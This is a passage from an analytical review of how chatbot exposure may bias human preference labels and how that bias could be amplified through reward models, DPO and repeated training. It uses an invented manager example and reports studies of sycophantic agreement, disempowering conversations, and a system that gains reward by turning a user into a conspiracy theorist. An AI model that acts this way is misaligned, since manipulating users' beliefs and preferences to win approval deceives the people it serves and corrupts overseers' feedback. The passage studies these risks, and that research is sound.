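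Even if a chatbot's influence were equally strong everywhere, it would change close choices the most. Suppose a contamination of c = 0.5 favors answers that keep the model's wording, which is about the size of the effect in the picture game with synonyms.

| Chance of choosing that answer on its merits | Chance with contamination |
|---|---|
| 50% | 62% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 5% | 8% |

An evenly matched pair moves by 12 percentage points, and a lopsided one by 3.

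A chatbot's framing probably influences raters more on unfamiliar subjects, and when they could defend several standards but haven't decided which matters most, as with management advice, tone or political neutrality. It should influence them less on questions with a checkable answer, provided that they check. Raters may be most easily influenced on greetings and other trivial exchanges, since people often have no preference about them, though a bias there would mostly affect a model's manner.

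Letting raters call two answers equal would keep some of the closest choices out of the data, or at least mark them as close. The manager doesn't have that option, so she has to find some reason to choose between two sensible answers.

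## Do raters and users favor what a model has already said?

The most direct test would randomly assign people to two groups, have one group talk with the chatbot, and then show both groups the manager's two answers. If the group that had used the chatbot chose A, the burnout plan, more often, and the chat had taught them nothing true about the employee, the difference would be contamination.

Yakura and colleagues came close to testing whether people favor what a model has already said, using single words. In 63% of choices, people picked the synonym their chatbot had used. None of the studies below tests this with whole answers. Some control who sees an AI's opinion but measure a different kind of judgment. Others measure preferences, but what people had read beforehand is unknown. The studies of real users have no unexposed group for comparison.

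### Labels that follow an AI's suggestions

Annotation experiments are the closest in design because the researchers decide who sees the AI's opinion, though annotators sort text into categories instead of choosing between answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations. Most of the experiment used 200 quotes from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, with 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

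In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller experiment in which four policy experts assigned 20 topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without.

| Who labeled | Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
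| Crowdworkers | GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Crowdworkers | GPT-4's measured accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Policy experts | Agreement with GPT-4 beyond chance (kappa) | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Policy experts | GPT-4's labels that the expert also gave | 44.0% | 71.4% |
| Policy experts | The expert's labels that GPT-4 also gave | 57.7% | 79.5% |

F1 combines the two kinds of percentage in the last two rows into a single score. GPT-4's labels were the same with and without suggestions, so its measured accuracy rose only because the labels of the people who served as the standard had moved toward its own. A developer who tests a model against the judgments of people who have read its output could overrate the model in the same way.

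Majority voting exaggerates how far the individual crowdworkers moved. If five people each independently chose a suggested label 45% of the time, at least three of them would choose it about 41% of the time. If each chose it 70% of the time, at least three would choose it about 84% of the time. A 25-point shift in individual choices can therefore shift the majority's choice by more than 40 points, though this is only a rough guide because some labels are more obvious than others.

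The format of the suggestions made little difference. Results fell between 81 and 87% whether annotators saw a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted on the form. Haste does not explain the shift well. The crowdworkers took longer with suggestions than without, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions, and they failed comprehension checks about as often. The experts, however, worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96 without.

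Some of the shift may be improvement, since unaided annotators with 20 labels to consider probably overlooked some that applied, but there is no answer key to check against. A study that used the suggestions could still give a health department a very different idea of why people were vaccinated. Unaided majorities found the motive "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes, while majorities who had seen GPT-4's list found it in 19.

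In an earlier stage of their study, Choi and colleagues had the experts draw up the topics themselves. Two experts worked unaided and ended with 27 topics. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and ended with 12, mostly by merging or removing its suggestions. The final list of 20, which all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. The experts defended that topic firmly, although it covered only about 6% of the material. The gap between 27 and 12 may be partly chance, since each team had only two people, who apparently read different interviews. Still, the manager could make a similar omission by refining the chatbot's diagnosis and never thinking of a new baby.

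Different models might also push the people they advise toward some of the same labels. GPT-4's labels matched those of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with an F1 of 0.62, while the two models matched the unaided crowdworkers with F1 scores of only 0.47 and 0.44.

The main difference from preference labels is that these suggestions answered the exact question the annotators faced and stayed on the screen while they decided. The manager's chatbot never told her which of two answers to prefer. A rater in a multi-turn session can see the model's earlier text, so the results apply better to that rater than to someone who used the chatbot last week.

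### A slight taste for a model's words

Juzek and Ward (2025) ran an experiment on preferences between whole texts in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. To find words that training on human preferences might encourage, they had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts. One version had been trained only to predict text, and the other had also been trained further, including on preference data. The further-trained version used "nuanced" about 80 times as often as the first version and "underscore" about 30 times as often.

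They then had this version write many abstracts from the same notes, and paired abstracts of similar content and length, one with many of its favored words and one with few. They recruited participants from the Global South, mostly Africa, because AI companies often recruit raters there. Across 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs, participants preferred the abstract with more favored words 52.4% of the time. In the formula for an exposed rater, that corresponds to a c of about 0.10, roughly a fifth of the value from the choice between single words.

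Even this small effect is uncertain. The ratings came from 213 people, and ratings by the same person are not independent. Juzek and Ward's regression accounts for this, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The 2.4-point lead over an even split is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors, too little to rule out chance. The regression result appears highly significant in the paper because the test compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%.

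Both abstracts in each pair came from the same model, so the result is about a few favored words and does not show whether people prefer a model's writing to a person's. Juzek and Ward also do not report how much the participants had used chatbots, so frequent users might account for all of the effect or none of it.

### Familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for a broader taste for typical text. They measured how typical an answer is by how probable its words are according to a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text. They then assumed that the reward people give an answer has this form:

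r(answer) = merit + α × log P(answer) + noise

If α is above zero, people reward an answer for being predictable, regardless of its merit. To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness score, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

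This estimate uses the average probability of an answer's words. If one answer's words are on average 10% more probable than the other's, an α of 0.57 adds 0.57 × ln(1.1) ≈ 0.05 to its reward, which raises its chance of being chosen from an even 50% to about 51%. If its words are twice as probable, its reward rises by 0.40 and its chance of being chosen rises to 60%.

Two answers with the same correctness score can still differ in merit, since the more typical one may be clearer or better organized. Longer answers also tend to be more predictable word by word, because each word has more context, and raters often prefer them. So α probably reflects differences in merit and length as well as a preference for typical answers.

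Zhang and colleagues explain this preference with several findings from psychology, but did not test which ones applied to HelpSteer's annotators. People tend to like things more when they have encountered them before (the mere-exposure effect). Text that is easy to read tends to seem truer and better. People also examine information less critically when it fits what they already think.

All of these could produce convergence, because contact with a chatbot changes what is familiar. Someone who has read a chatbot's answers for months probably finds its phrases and layout more predictable than a newcomer does. If α stays the same and only familiarity changes, Zhang's formula can be extended to give the contamination:

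c = α × (increase in A's familiarity − increase in B's familiarity)

Here familiarity is the logarithm of how predictable an answer's words are to a particular reader. Several turns about burnout make answer A more predictable to the manager, and may make answer B slightly more predictable too. If A's words became 10% more predictable relative to B's, c would be about 0.05, far below the invented value of 0.8. This is speculative, because Zhang and colleagues used one measure of typicality for all readers. But it suggests that easier reading alone would have a small effect on most pairs, and that a large effect would require the manager to believe the diagnosis or judge the answers by it.

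Familiarity also seems to affect some judgments more than others. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment with 1,000 people that statements seemed truer to people who had seen them earlier, but not more interesting, important or positive. The statements did not seem truer if people had already judged their truth the first time. Raters may therefore be influenced more by an answer that repeats a claim, such as that the employee is burned out, than by one that only has a familiar tone. The effect could still be different for long answers than for single statements.

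### Did the taste come before the chatbots?

If, before ever using a chatbot, people already liked the words a model tends to use, their preference is not evidence of convergence. It could still shape the model through their ratings, but ratings from people who had never used a chatbot would have the same effect.

Juzek and Ward give some reason to think that raters liked the words that models overuse before they had any contact with models. Nearly all of these words were already becoming more common before language models arrived. Raters tend to be young, so they may have been passing on their generation's vocabulary. They may also skim unfamiliar text and treat words like "nuanced" as a sign of quality, which would depend on the task rather than on earlier contact with models. The first versions of ChatGPT already overused "delve", before the public could have learned the habit from them.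 Paid raters may be an exception, since some of them had presumably worked with earlier models.

The preference for typical text probably predates chatbots too, because base models learn mainly from what people have written. But the two base models in Zhang's estimate came out in 2024 and 2025, so their training text probably included a good deal of chatbot output. An answer that these models score as typical may therefore be typical partly because it resembles that output.

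A model's habits are also weak evidence of what raters like, because they can have other causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam asked unnecessary follow-up questions after being trained on tasks with a simulated user. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some model families lose the most variety during supervised fine-tuning, before preferences between answers are involved.

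*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines why models so often correct themselves for emphasis, as in "It's not a job. It's a calling." It says the main cause is probably raters' taste, but notes that this is inferred from research on single words. Advertising copy and motivational posts in the training text could also have taught models the pattern.

People probably had some taste for typical text and fashionable words before they encountered chatbots. Chatbots may have strengthened that taste, but these studies cannot show whether they did, because none compares raters by how much they had used a model.

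### How users rate conversations that could change their views

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with the model's, or take over personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" and used a language model to rate its severity. Of 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, 0.076% had a severe risk of distorting beliefs. Of the conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three effects.

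Some of these conversations resemble the manager's. Possible distortions of belief were most often about other people's states of mind, and Claude sometimes diagnosed people it knew only from the user's account, as in "he is clearly a narcissist". Calling a tired employee burned out is a much milder example of this.

The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for all three kinds of risk and was consistent across subjects.

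In a small number of cases, the text showed that a user had actually been affected. Users who had adopted a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than average, while those who had acted against their own values, or adopted a value judgment that was not really theirs, did so far less often than average. The result for beliefs looks like convergence followed by approval, but the measure is partly circular because the signs that a user had adopted a belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people make when they are pleased. Signs of the other two effects often included regret, as Sharma and colleagues point out.

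The ratings also can't be compared with how users would have rated a different answer. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by confirming what the user already thought, so many users may have wanted reassurance and received it. In those cases Claude moved toward the user's view, and users rewarded ordinary sycophancy with a thumbs-up. The higher ratings therefore show that users often approve of conversations that could mislead them, but not that earlier contact with Claude changed what they approve of.

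The researchers also checked whether a reward model had the same tendency. They generated 360 conversations that invited disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best ones. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The reward model did not clearly show the bias found in users' ratings, perhaps because it was trained on other data.

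### When an echo looks like approval

Few users press a rating button, so some developers look for approval in the user's next message instead. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *WildFeedback* with 148,715 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, which Blevins also used to measure convergence. They wanted preferences from real users, partly because a model trained on its own judgments can drift further toward its own biases. But real users have read a lot of the model's output, so their feedback may not be independent of it.

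Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 label each user message for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The nine signs of satisfaction include gratitude and praise, but also "Acknowledgment", where the user confirms having understood or agreed, and "Compliance", where the user follows a suggestion. Suppose the manager writes, "OK, how do I bring up his burnout without embarrassing him?" Both labels could fit because she seems to have accepted the diagnosis, though she may only have borrowed the word "burnout".

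GPT-4's satisfaction labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.69. This agreement does not rule out the mistake, because a human reader could make it too. The manager's message does not show whether she believes her employee is burned out.

Mistaking a user's echo of the model for satisfaction would have a limited effect on WildFeedback. In the version of the dataset built with GPT-4, the rejected answer in each pair is one that a user complained about, and GPT-4 writes the preferred one. Complaints were more than three times as common as signs of satisfaction. Convergence could still bias the data by omission, because a manager who has accepted the diagnosis of "burnout" has no reason to complain about it, so the answer that introduced it would never appear as a rejected one.

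Other methods rely more on a user's failure to object. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that computes a reward from the user's next message. It counts the previous exchange as more favorable if the user continues without correcting the response or repeating her preferences. The manager's question about how to bring up his burnout would meet that condition.

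A bare repetition could have an effect under the method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). For each word of its answer, the model computes how probable the word is with and without knowledge of the user's reply:

signal = log P(word | request, reply, earlier words) − log P(word | request, earlier words)

Training reinforces words that receive a positive signal. In the paper's example, a user asks for only yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The model should assign the extra words a lower probability when the complaint is in its context, so training discourages them.

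Suppose the model gave "burnout" a 30% chance at one point in its answer to the manager. Given a reply that contains "burnout", it might raise that to 60%, because models are more likely to produce words that are already in the text before them. The signal would be ln(0.60/0.30) ≈ 0.69, and training would make "burnout" more likely in the next model. An adopted word could therefore affect training directly, even if the manager's judgment and preferences haven't changed. These numbers are invented, and a capable model might treat "I'm not sure it's burnout" as evidence against the word.

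Correcting for the gap between what users do and what they prefer would not solve this problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats an action such as copying an answer as the result of both the user's preference and whether the user bothers to act on it, and aims to recover the preference. But if the chat has changed the manager's preference, the method would at best recover the changed one.

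Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Misinterpreting users' repetition of the model's framing could be one of many sources of noise in such training.

### Raters who penalize a model's style

Exposure can also turn people against a model's wording. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, participants preferred the abstract with more favored words 54.5% of the time if it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time if it did. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" does to many readers, but say that confirming this would take more data.

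Their overall figure of 52.4% probably understates such reactions. Because of the backlash against "delve", they had excluded from the experiment every abstract containing any of 21 well-known "AI words", such as "realm" and "groundbreaking", which raters would be most likely to penalize.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the weight people give to different qualities of an answer drifts over time, so developers have to recalibrate their reward models regularly. Possible causes could include growing familiarity with chatbots, weariness with them, or higher expectations as models improve.

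Exposure could influence the same rater in both directions. After months with a chatbot, the manager might mark down an answer for its stock phrases and still favor one that assumes burnout. If researchers averaged over all her choices, the two effects could cancel out, hiding the fact that exposure had changed many of her labels.

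## How could a small tilt in labels become a larger one in the model?

Suppose a conversation about burnout makes many managers slightly more likely to choose the burnout plan. This tilt can shrink or grow as developers pool the labels, fit a reward model to them and use that model to train the chatbot.

### Pooling the labels

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the chance that a pooled label favors answer A as an average over the states that raters may be in when they judge. If the state is exposure to the model instead of stress, and raters are either exposed or unexposed, this becomes

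P(A preferred to B) = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × p₁ = p₀ + f × (p₁ − p₀)

where f is the share of labels from exposed raters, p₀ is the chance that an unexposed rater picks A, and p₁ is the chance that an exposed rater does.

In an invented example, two answers are equally good, so unexposed raters pick each half the time. One answer keeps the chatbot's earlier framing, and exposed raters pick it 63% of the time, the rate at which people chose their chatbot's synonym in the picture game. If half of the raters are exposed, raters overall pick that answer 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 63% = 56.5% of the time.

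Collecting more labels reduces random error but does not shrink the 6.5-point tilt away from 50%. With 1,000 labels from independent raters, chance typically moves the share by about 1.6 percentage points, and with 100,000 labels by about 0.16.

Raters who share working conditions may also make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the pooled share less certain but doesn't change the average tilt. Nobody has measured it directly among people who label preferences for chatbots.

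A model can learn only the part of its raters' biases that they share. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for raters who favor a feature of an answer to different degrees. The chatbot has no information about who gave each label, so it can't reproduce one rater's quirk, but it can learn the raters' average bias as if it were a sign of quality. They also prove that no one can tell from the labels whether a feature makes answers better or every rater overvalues it by the same amount, because both lead to the same choices.

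If 56.5% of labels favor the answer that keeps the framing, a reward model fit with the Bradley–Terry formula would learn to score that answer ln(0.565/0.435) ≈ 0.26 higher, although the two answers are equally good.

### Training against the reward

Shapira and colleagues take a reward as given and work out which behaviors training will make more common. If training fully achieves its goal of a high average reward with a penalty for straying from the starting model, the new model is a reweighted version of the old one:

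new P(answer) = starting P(answer) × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of the training, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let g be any feature of an answer, for example 1 if the answer agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in average g = covariance of g and e^(β × reward) / Z

where the covariance is over answers from the starting model. A behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it tend to have a higher exponentiated reward. For a behavior that appears in a share p of the starting model's answers, this simplifies to

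change in share = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

M₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among answers with the behavior, and M₀ is the same average among the rest. If the starting model almost always or almost never shows the behavior, p × (1 − p) is close to zero and the share has little room to change.

When training is weak, a behavior becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher mean reward than answers that don't. This is the mean-gap condition. The condition can fail when training is strong, because exponentiating the rewards gives most of the weight to the answers with the highest rewards. A few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards could then make agreement more common, even if agreeing answers have a lower mean reward.

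Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the raters using comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. They average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins each comparison. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, the reward favors agreement on average whenever this number is positive. If the formula fits only approximately, the number has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

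An agreeing answer can win most comparisons and still become less common in training. Suppose it wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is much better. It wins about 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so weak training would make it rarer. Similarly, a few excellent answers that reconsider the burnout diagnosis could outweigh many narrow wins for answers that keep it.

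To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

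The researchers then sampled several answers from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user's error on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less likely on the others. This was a fair test of whether the gaps predict the direction of change, because the researchers had measured them on a different model's answers. But the experiments began with finished reward models, so they can't show that biased raters caused the gaps. Correction also had a higher average score than agreement on most prompts, so training on a reward doesn't inevitably encourage agreement.

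### From agreement to framing

Shapira and colleagues study agreement with the user's view, but their covariance formula holds for any feature of an answer. So g could instead be set to 1 when an answer keeps the assistant's earlier framing, though they do not apply the formula this way.

Suppose that, when the manager asks for help with the talk, 30% of the starting model's answers keep the burnout framing and the rest leave the cause open. The two kinds are equally good, but the learned reward is 0.26 higher for answers that keep the framing. Training at strength β then multiplies the odds of keeping the framing by e^(0.26 × β). At a strength of 1, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.56, so about 36% of answers keep the framing. At a strength of 5, the odds rise to 1.58, or about 61% of answers, so a 6.5-point tilt in the labels produces a 31-point change in the model's answers.

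| Exposed raters | How often exposed raters pick the framing | Learned reward gap | Share of answers after training, strength 1 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Half | 63% | 0.26 | 36% | 61% |
| All | 63% | 0.53 | 42% | 86% |
| Half | 52.4% | 0.05 | 31% | 35% |

The third row is relevant to multi-turn sessions, where every rater has read the earlier turns. The last row uses the 52.4% from Juzek and Ward's comparisons of whole abstracts instead of the 63% from choices between single words. With a tilt of that size, strong training adds only 5 points.

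An experiment by Ferrara and colleagues suggests that a strength of 5 is within the range of real training. They added a signature to each answer in a public dataset and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favored women's names by about 1.0 in log-odds, roughly four times the gap in the example. They then trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model but aims at the same ideal result. After training, a small model that had signed with women's names half the time did so 96% of the time. Under the reweighting formula, this corresponds to a strength between 3 and 4.

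With real annotators, the outcome was less predictable. The 227 people behind a dataset called MultiPref favored longer answers and formatted answers about equally, at 0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds, or around 73% of the time. Some of this preference may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes better. After DPO, the small model's answers were a third longer than before, but the share with formatting rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the margin of error. The model had learned the preference for formatting, since it predicted the annotators' choices better when the two answers differed in formatting, but its own answers barely reflected it. The researchers do not explain the difference, and nobody knows whether a preference for a familiar framing would change a model's answers substantially, as the preference for length did, or little if at all, as the preference for formatting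 did.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Developers would subtract a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim:

λ = (1/β) × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if this is negative

In the example with framing, λ is 0.26, which returns the share to exactly 30%. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the corrected one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The researchers prove this but don't test it. The method also needs a program that reliably detects agreement during training.

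A penalty on framing would be harder to apply than the penalty on agreement. The agreement penalty covers only cases where the user is wrong, so a framing penalty would have to cover only cases where the assistant's earlier framing is unsupported. In the manager's case, someone would need to know that the employee may not be burned out. Penalizing all continuity with the earlier framing would also penalize the model for keeping a correct diagnosis.

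### When the tilt cancels out

After several turns about burnout, most of the answers the chatbot could give will keep the diagnosis, and when both answers in a pair keep it, the contamination cancels out. Ferrara's team finds the same cancellation for any feature that both answers share. In Shapira's analysis, only mixed pairs, where one answer has the behavior and the other doesn't, can create the reward gap. This objection is serious because two answers sampled from the same model in the same conversation usually have a lot in common.

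If 95% of the model's answers keep the framing, fewer than one in ten random pairs will be mixed, compared with 42% when the share is 30%. Training also has little room to raise the share further. Even at a strength of 5, a reward gap of 0.26 raises it only from 95% to 98.6%.

This increase cuts the share of answers that reconsider the diagnosis from 5% to 1.4%, a drop of nearly three-quarters. In theory, this can happen even when mixed pairs are rare, because the learned gap depends on how raters choose in those pairs, not on how many there are. In practice, a reward model trained on very few of them may not learn the pattern.

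Answers that revise an earlier framing are therefore the clearest case in which the tilt does not cancel out. In the manager's comparison, for example, answer A keeps the diagnosis and answer B reopens it. If raters tend to reject such revisions, a model could learn to defend its first guess.

Comparisons between models could also enlarge the tilt. A rater might work with one chatbot for weeks and then compare it with its intended successor. If the old model tends to write "burnout" and the new one asks what is wrong, the rater's habits favor the old model. Training on these labels would push the successor toward its predecessor's framing. The same could happen when raters compare a chatbot's answer with text that a person wrote, because the person is less likely to share the chatbot's habits. A rater who is tired of those habits would tilt the labels the other way.

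Where the rater picked up the framing also affects what a reward model can learn. If the framing appeared earlier in the same conversation, it is part of the reward model's input, and the model may learn a general rule that answers should keep what the assistant has already said. If the rater picked it up in other conversations, those aren't in the input, so the model can only learn that "burnout" itself earns a higher reward. The trained chatbot might then bring up burnout in its first reply to the next manager.

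### Random errors and a shared tilt

Reward models can tolerate many wrong labels, which might suggest that a tilt of a few points is harmless. Wu tested this tolerance by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in Bai and colleagues' dataset, then training reward models on the result. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers in the test set halved for a small model when 16% of the labels were swapped, and for a larger model at 33%.

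Accuracy showed little of the damage, since swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy on the untouched test labels by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half of the labels swapped, a reward model trained on clean labels rated the picks no better than random ones. The damaged model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

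Random swaps weaken a preference without reversing it. If raters pick an answer with probability p and a share s of the labels is swapped, the probability becomes

p + s × (1 − 2p)

If 20% of labels are swapped, an answer that would have won 70% of comparisons wins 62%, and one that would have won 50% still wins 50%. The better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped.

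A shared tilt can put the worse answer ahead. In the example where half the raters are exposed, an answer that should win 45% of the time would win almost 52%. Changing only 6.5% of the labels on these pairs would raise a framing's win rate from 50% to 56.5%, provided that every change favored that framing. Wu's figures of 16% and 33% are therefore not a safe limit for this kind of bias.

Another of Wu's tests is closer to the manager's situation. Swapping all the labels in the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while doing the same to the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Exposure should also affect close choices most, though it would change only some of those labels.

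A shared tilt could be even harder to notice than these swaps. Wu tested the models on labels without added errors, but developers often take their test labels from the same raters as their training labels. A reward model that learns the raters' tilt could then be more accurate on those test labels.

### Repeated rounds of training

Developers train new versions on new labels, so a small effect might accumulate, depending partly on which model each round starts from. If each round starts from the previous model, has a strength of 1, and uses labels with the same tilt, the share of answers that keep the burnout framing rises from 30% to 36% after the first round, then to 42%, 48%, 55% and 61%. Five such rounds have the same effect as one round at a strength of 5. If developers return to the original model every time, the share stays at 36% unless the raters change.

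*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) suggests that users' preferences may drift toward a model's existing tendencies, and that repeated preference training could then strengthen those tendencies. In its experiments with fine-tuning on documents, rather than preference training, traits rarely grew stronger. This is some evidence that amplification isn't automatic, but these experiments had no human raters, so they didn't test the effect of drifting preferences.

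*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) mathematically analyzes a feedback loop in which a model's outputs change users' preferences, the changed preferences determine which outputs people keep, and developers retrain the model on the kept outputs.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when a system can influence the preferences people use to judge it. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes this and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores the same action +100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them gets a higher total by influencing him (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for three steps) than by leaving him alone.

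Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to an objective that counts only a person's final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The manager likewise chooses after several turns about burnout. If developers rewarded the chatbot for the whole conversation, it could learn to introduce a diagnosis early because later answers about that diagnosis would then score better. Rewarding each answer separately removes most of that incentive, since the early reply gets no credit for the later choice. Some remains because an answer can also change someone's preferences while she reads it.

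Convergence doesn't require any such incentive. The manager can pick up "burnout" from a chatbot that gains nothing by it, and her later labels can still carry it into the next model. Carroll and colleagues also argue that retraining the reward model on fresh preferences may not correct the problem, because a person whose preferences have changed will report the changed ones. A manager who now thinks of tired employees as burned out will sincerely ask for burnout plans. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in and support it with constructed examples, not observations of users.

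Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a similar loop across a whole population. In their mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes private measurements and also learns from the AI, which in turn learns from all the users. Users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on. The group almost surely fails to settle on the truth if

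(number of users) × (AI's trust in each user) × (users' trust in the AI) > 1

where a trust of 1 means giving someone else's estimate as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough. This makes lock-in look almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users, but the researchers point out that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users.

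In one simulation, 100 language-model agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that based its opinions on theirs. On all four topics, the agents' views ended up clustered near one end of the scale. The researchers had instructed the agents to trust the authority, so the result mainly illustrates the mechanism.

Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in real users' messages from WildChat. Over time, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version. When the researchers tracked the most active users individually, all six measures pointed toward a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred. They also measured what people write about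 rather than which answers they prefer, so this is weak evidence for the loop that would spread the burnout framing.

Changes in people's standards can also obscure the effect of repeated training. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers tuned an AI evaluator to match people's ratings of research ideas, used it to select new ideas, and collected a second wave of ratings. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But the score of one human-written idea, included unchanged in both waves, rose by 0.44 points, so the apparent improvement disappeared after accounting for the drift in ratings. Without this repeated idea, the researchers would have attributed the higher scores to the model. The cause of the drift is unclear and may have nothing to do with exposure to AI.

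### When AI judges replace raters

The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift toward using language models to compare answers. An AI judge normally has no memory of weeks of chatting with the model, which removes one source of bias. Shapira and colleagues think their results support using feedback from AI or written rules, which could avoid human annotators' biases.

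AI judges also have biases, some of which resemble people's. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that GPT-4 and human raters both favored longer answers, lists, bold text and an affirmative tone, and that GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger. If a developer uses one judge for everything, its bias affects every label. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculation, the correlation between labels is 1 for that bias, so collecting more labels doesn't average it out.

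One worry is that training makes a model write more predictably and also rate predictable writing more highly, so that as a judge it would reward its own habits. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models at successive stages of training. The trained models wrote short stories that were 7 to 9% more predictable per token in one family and 24 to 25% more in the other, as measured by a model from outside the family.

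The trained models hardly changed as judges. When asked which of two stories was better, none became more likely to pick the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point in the best estimate, though an increase of up to about 5 points remained possible for the pairs that differed most. This counts against the idea that preference training automatically gives a judge the writer's tastes. It doesn't rule out a loop in which a model judges its own answers, because the experiment used only ten story prompts and the models judged stories from the other family.

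An AI judge that reads the manager's whole conversation also sees "burnout" in turn after turn. Wu's experiments suggest that what a judge has just read can sway it. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost never accepted the false claim, but some of that resistance depended on seeing their own reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when it had given reasons, and 52% of the time when it had given only its choice. When the user instead insisted that the other answer was much better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Wu did not test whether judges favor an answer because it continues the conversation's framing.

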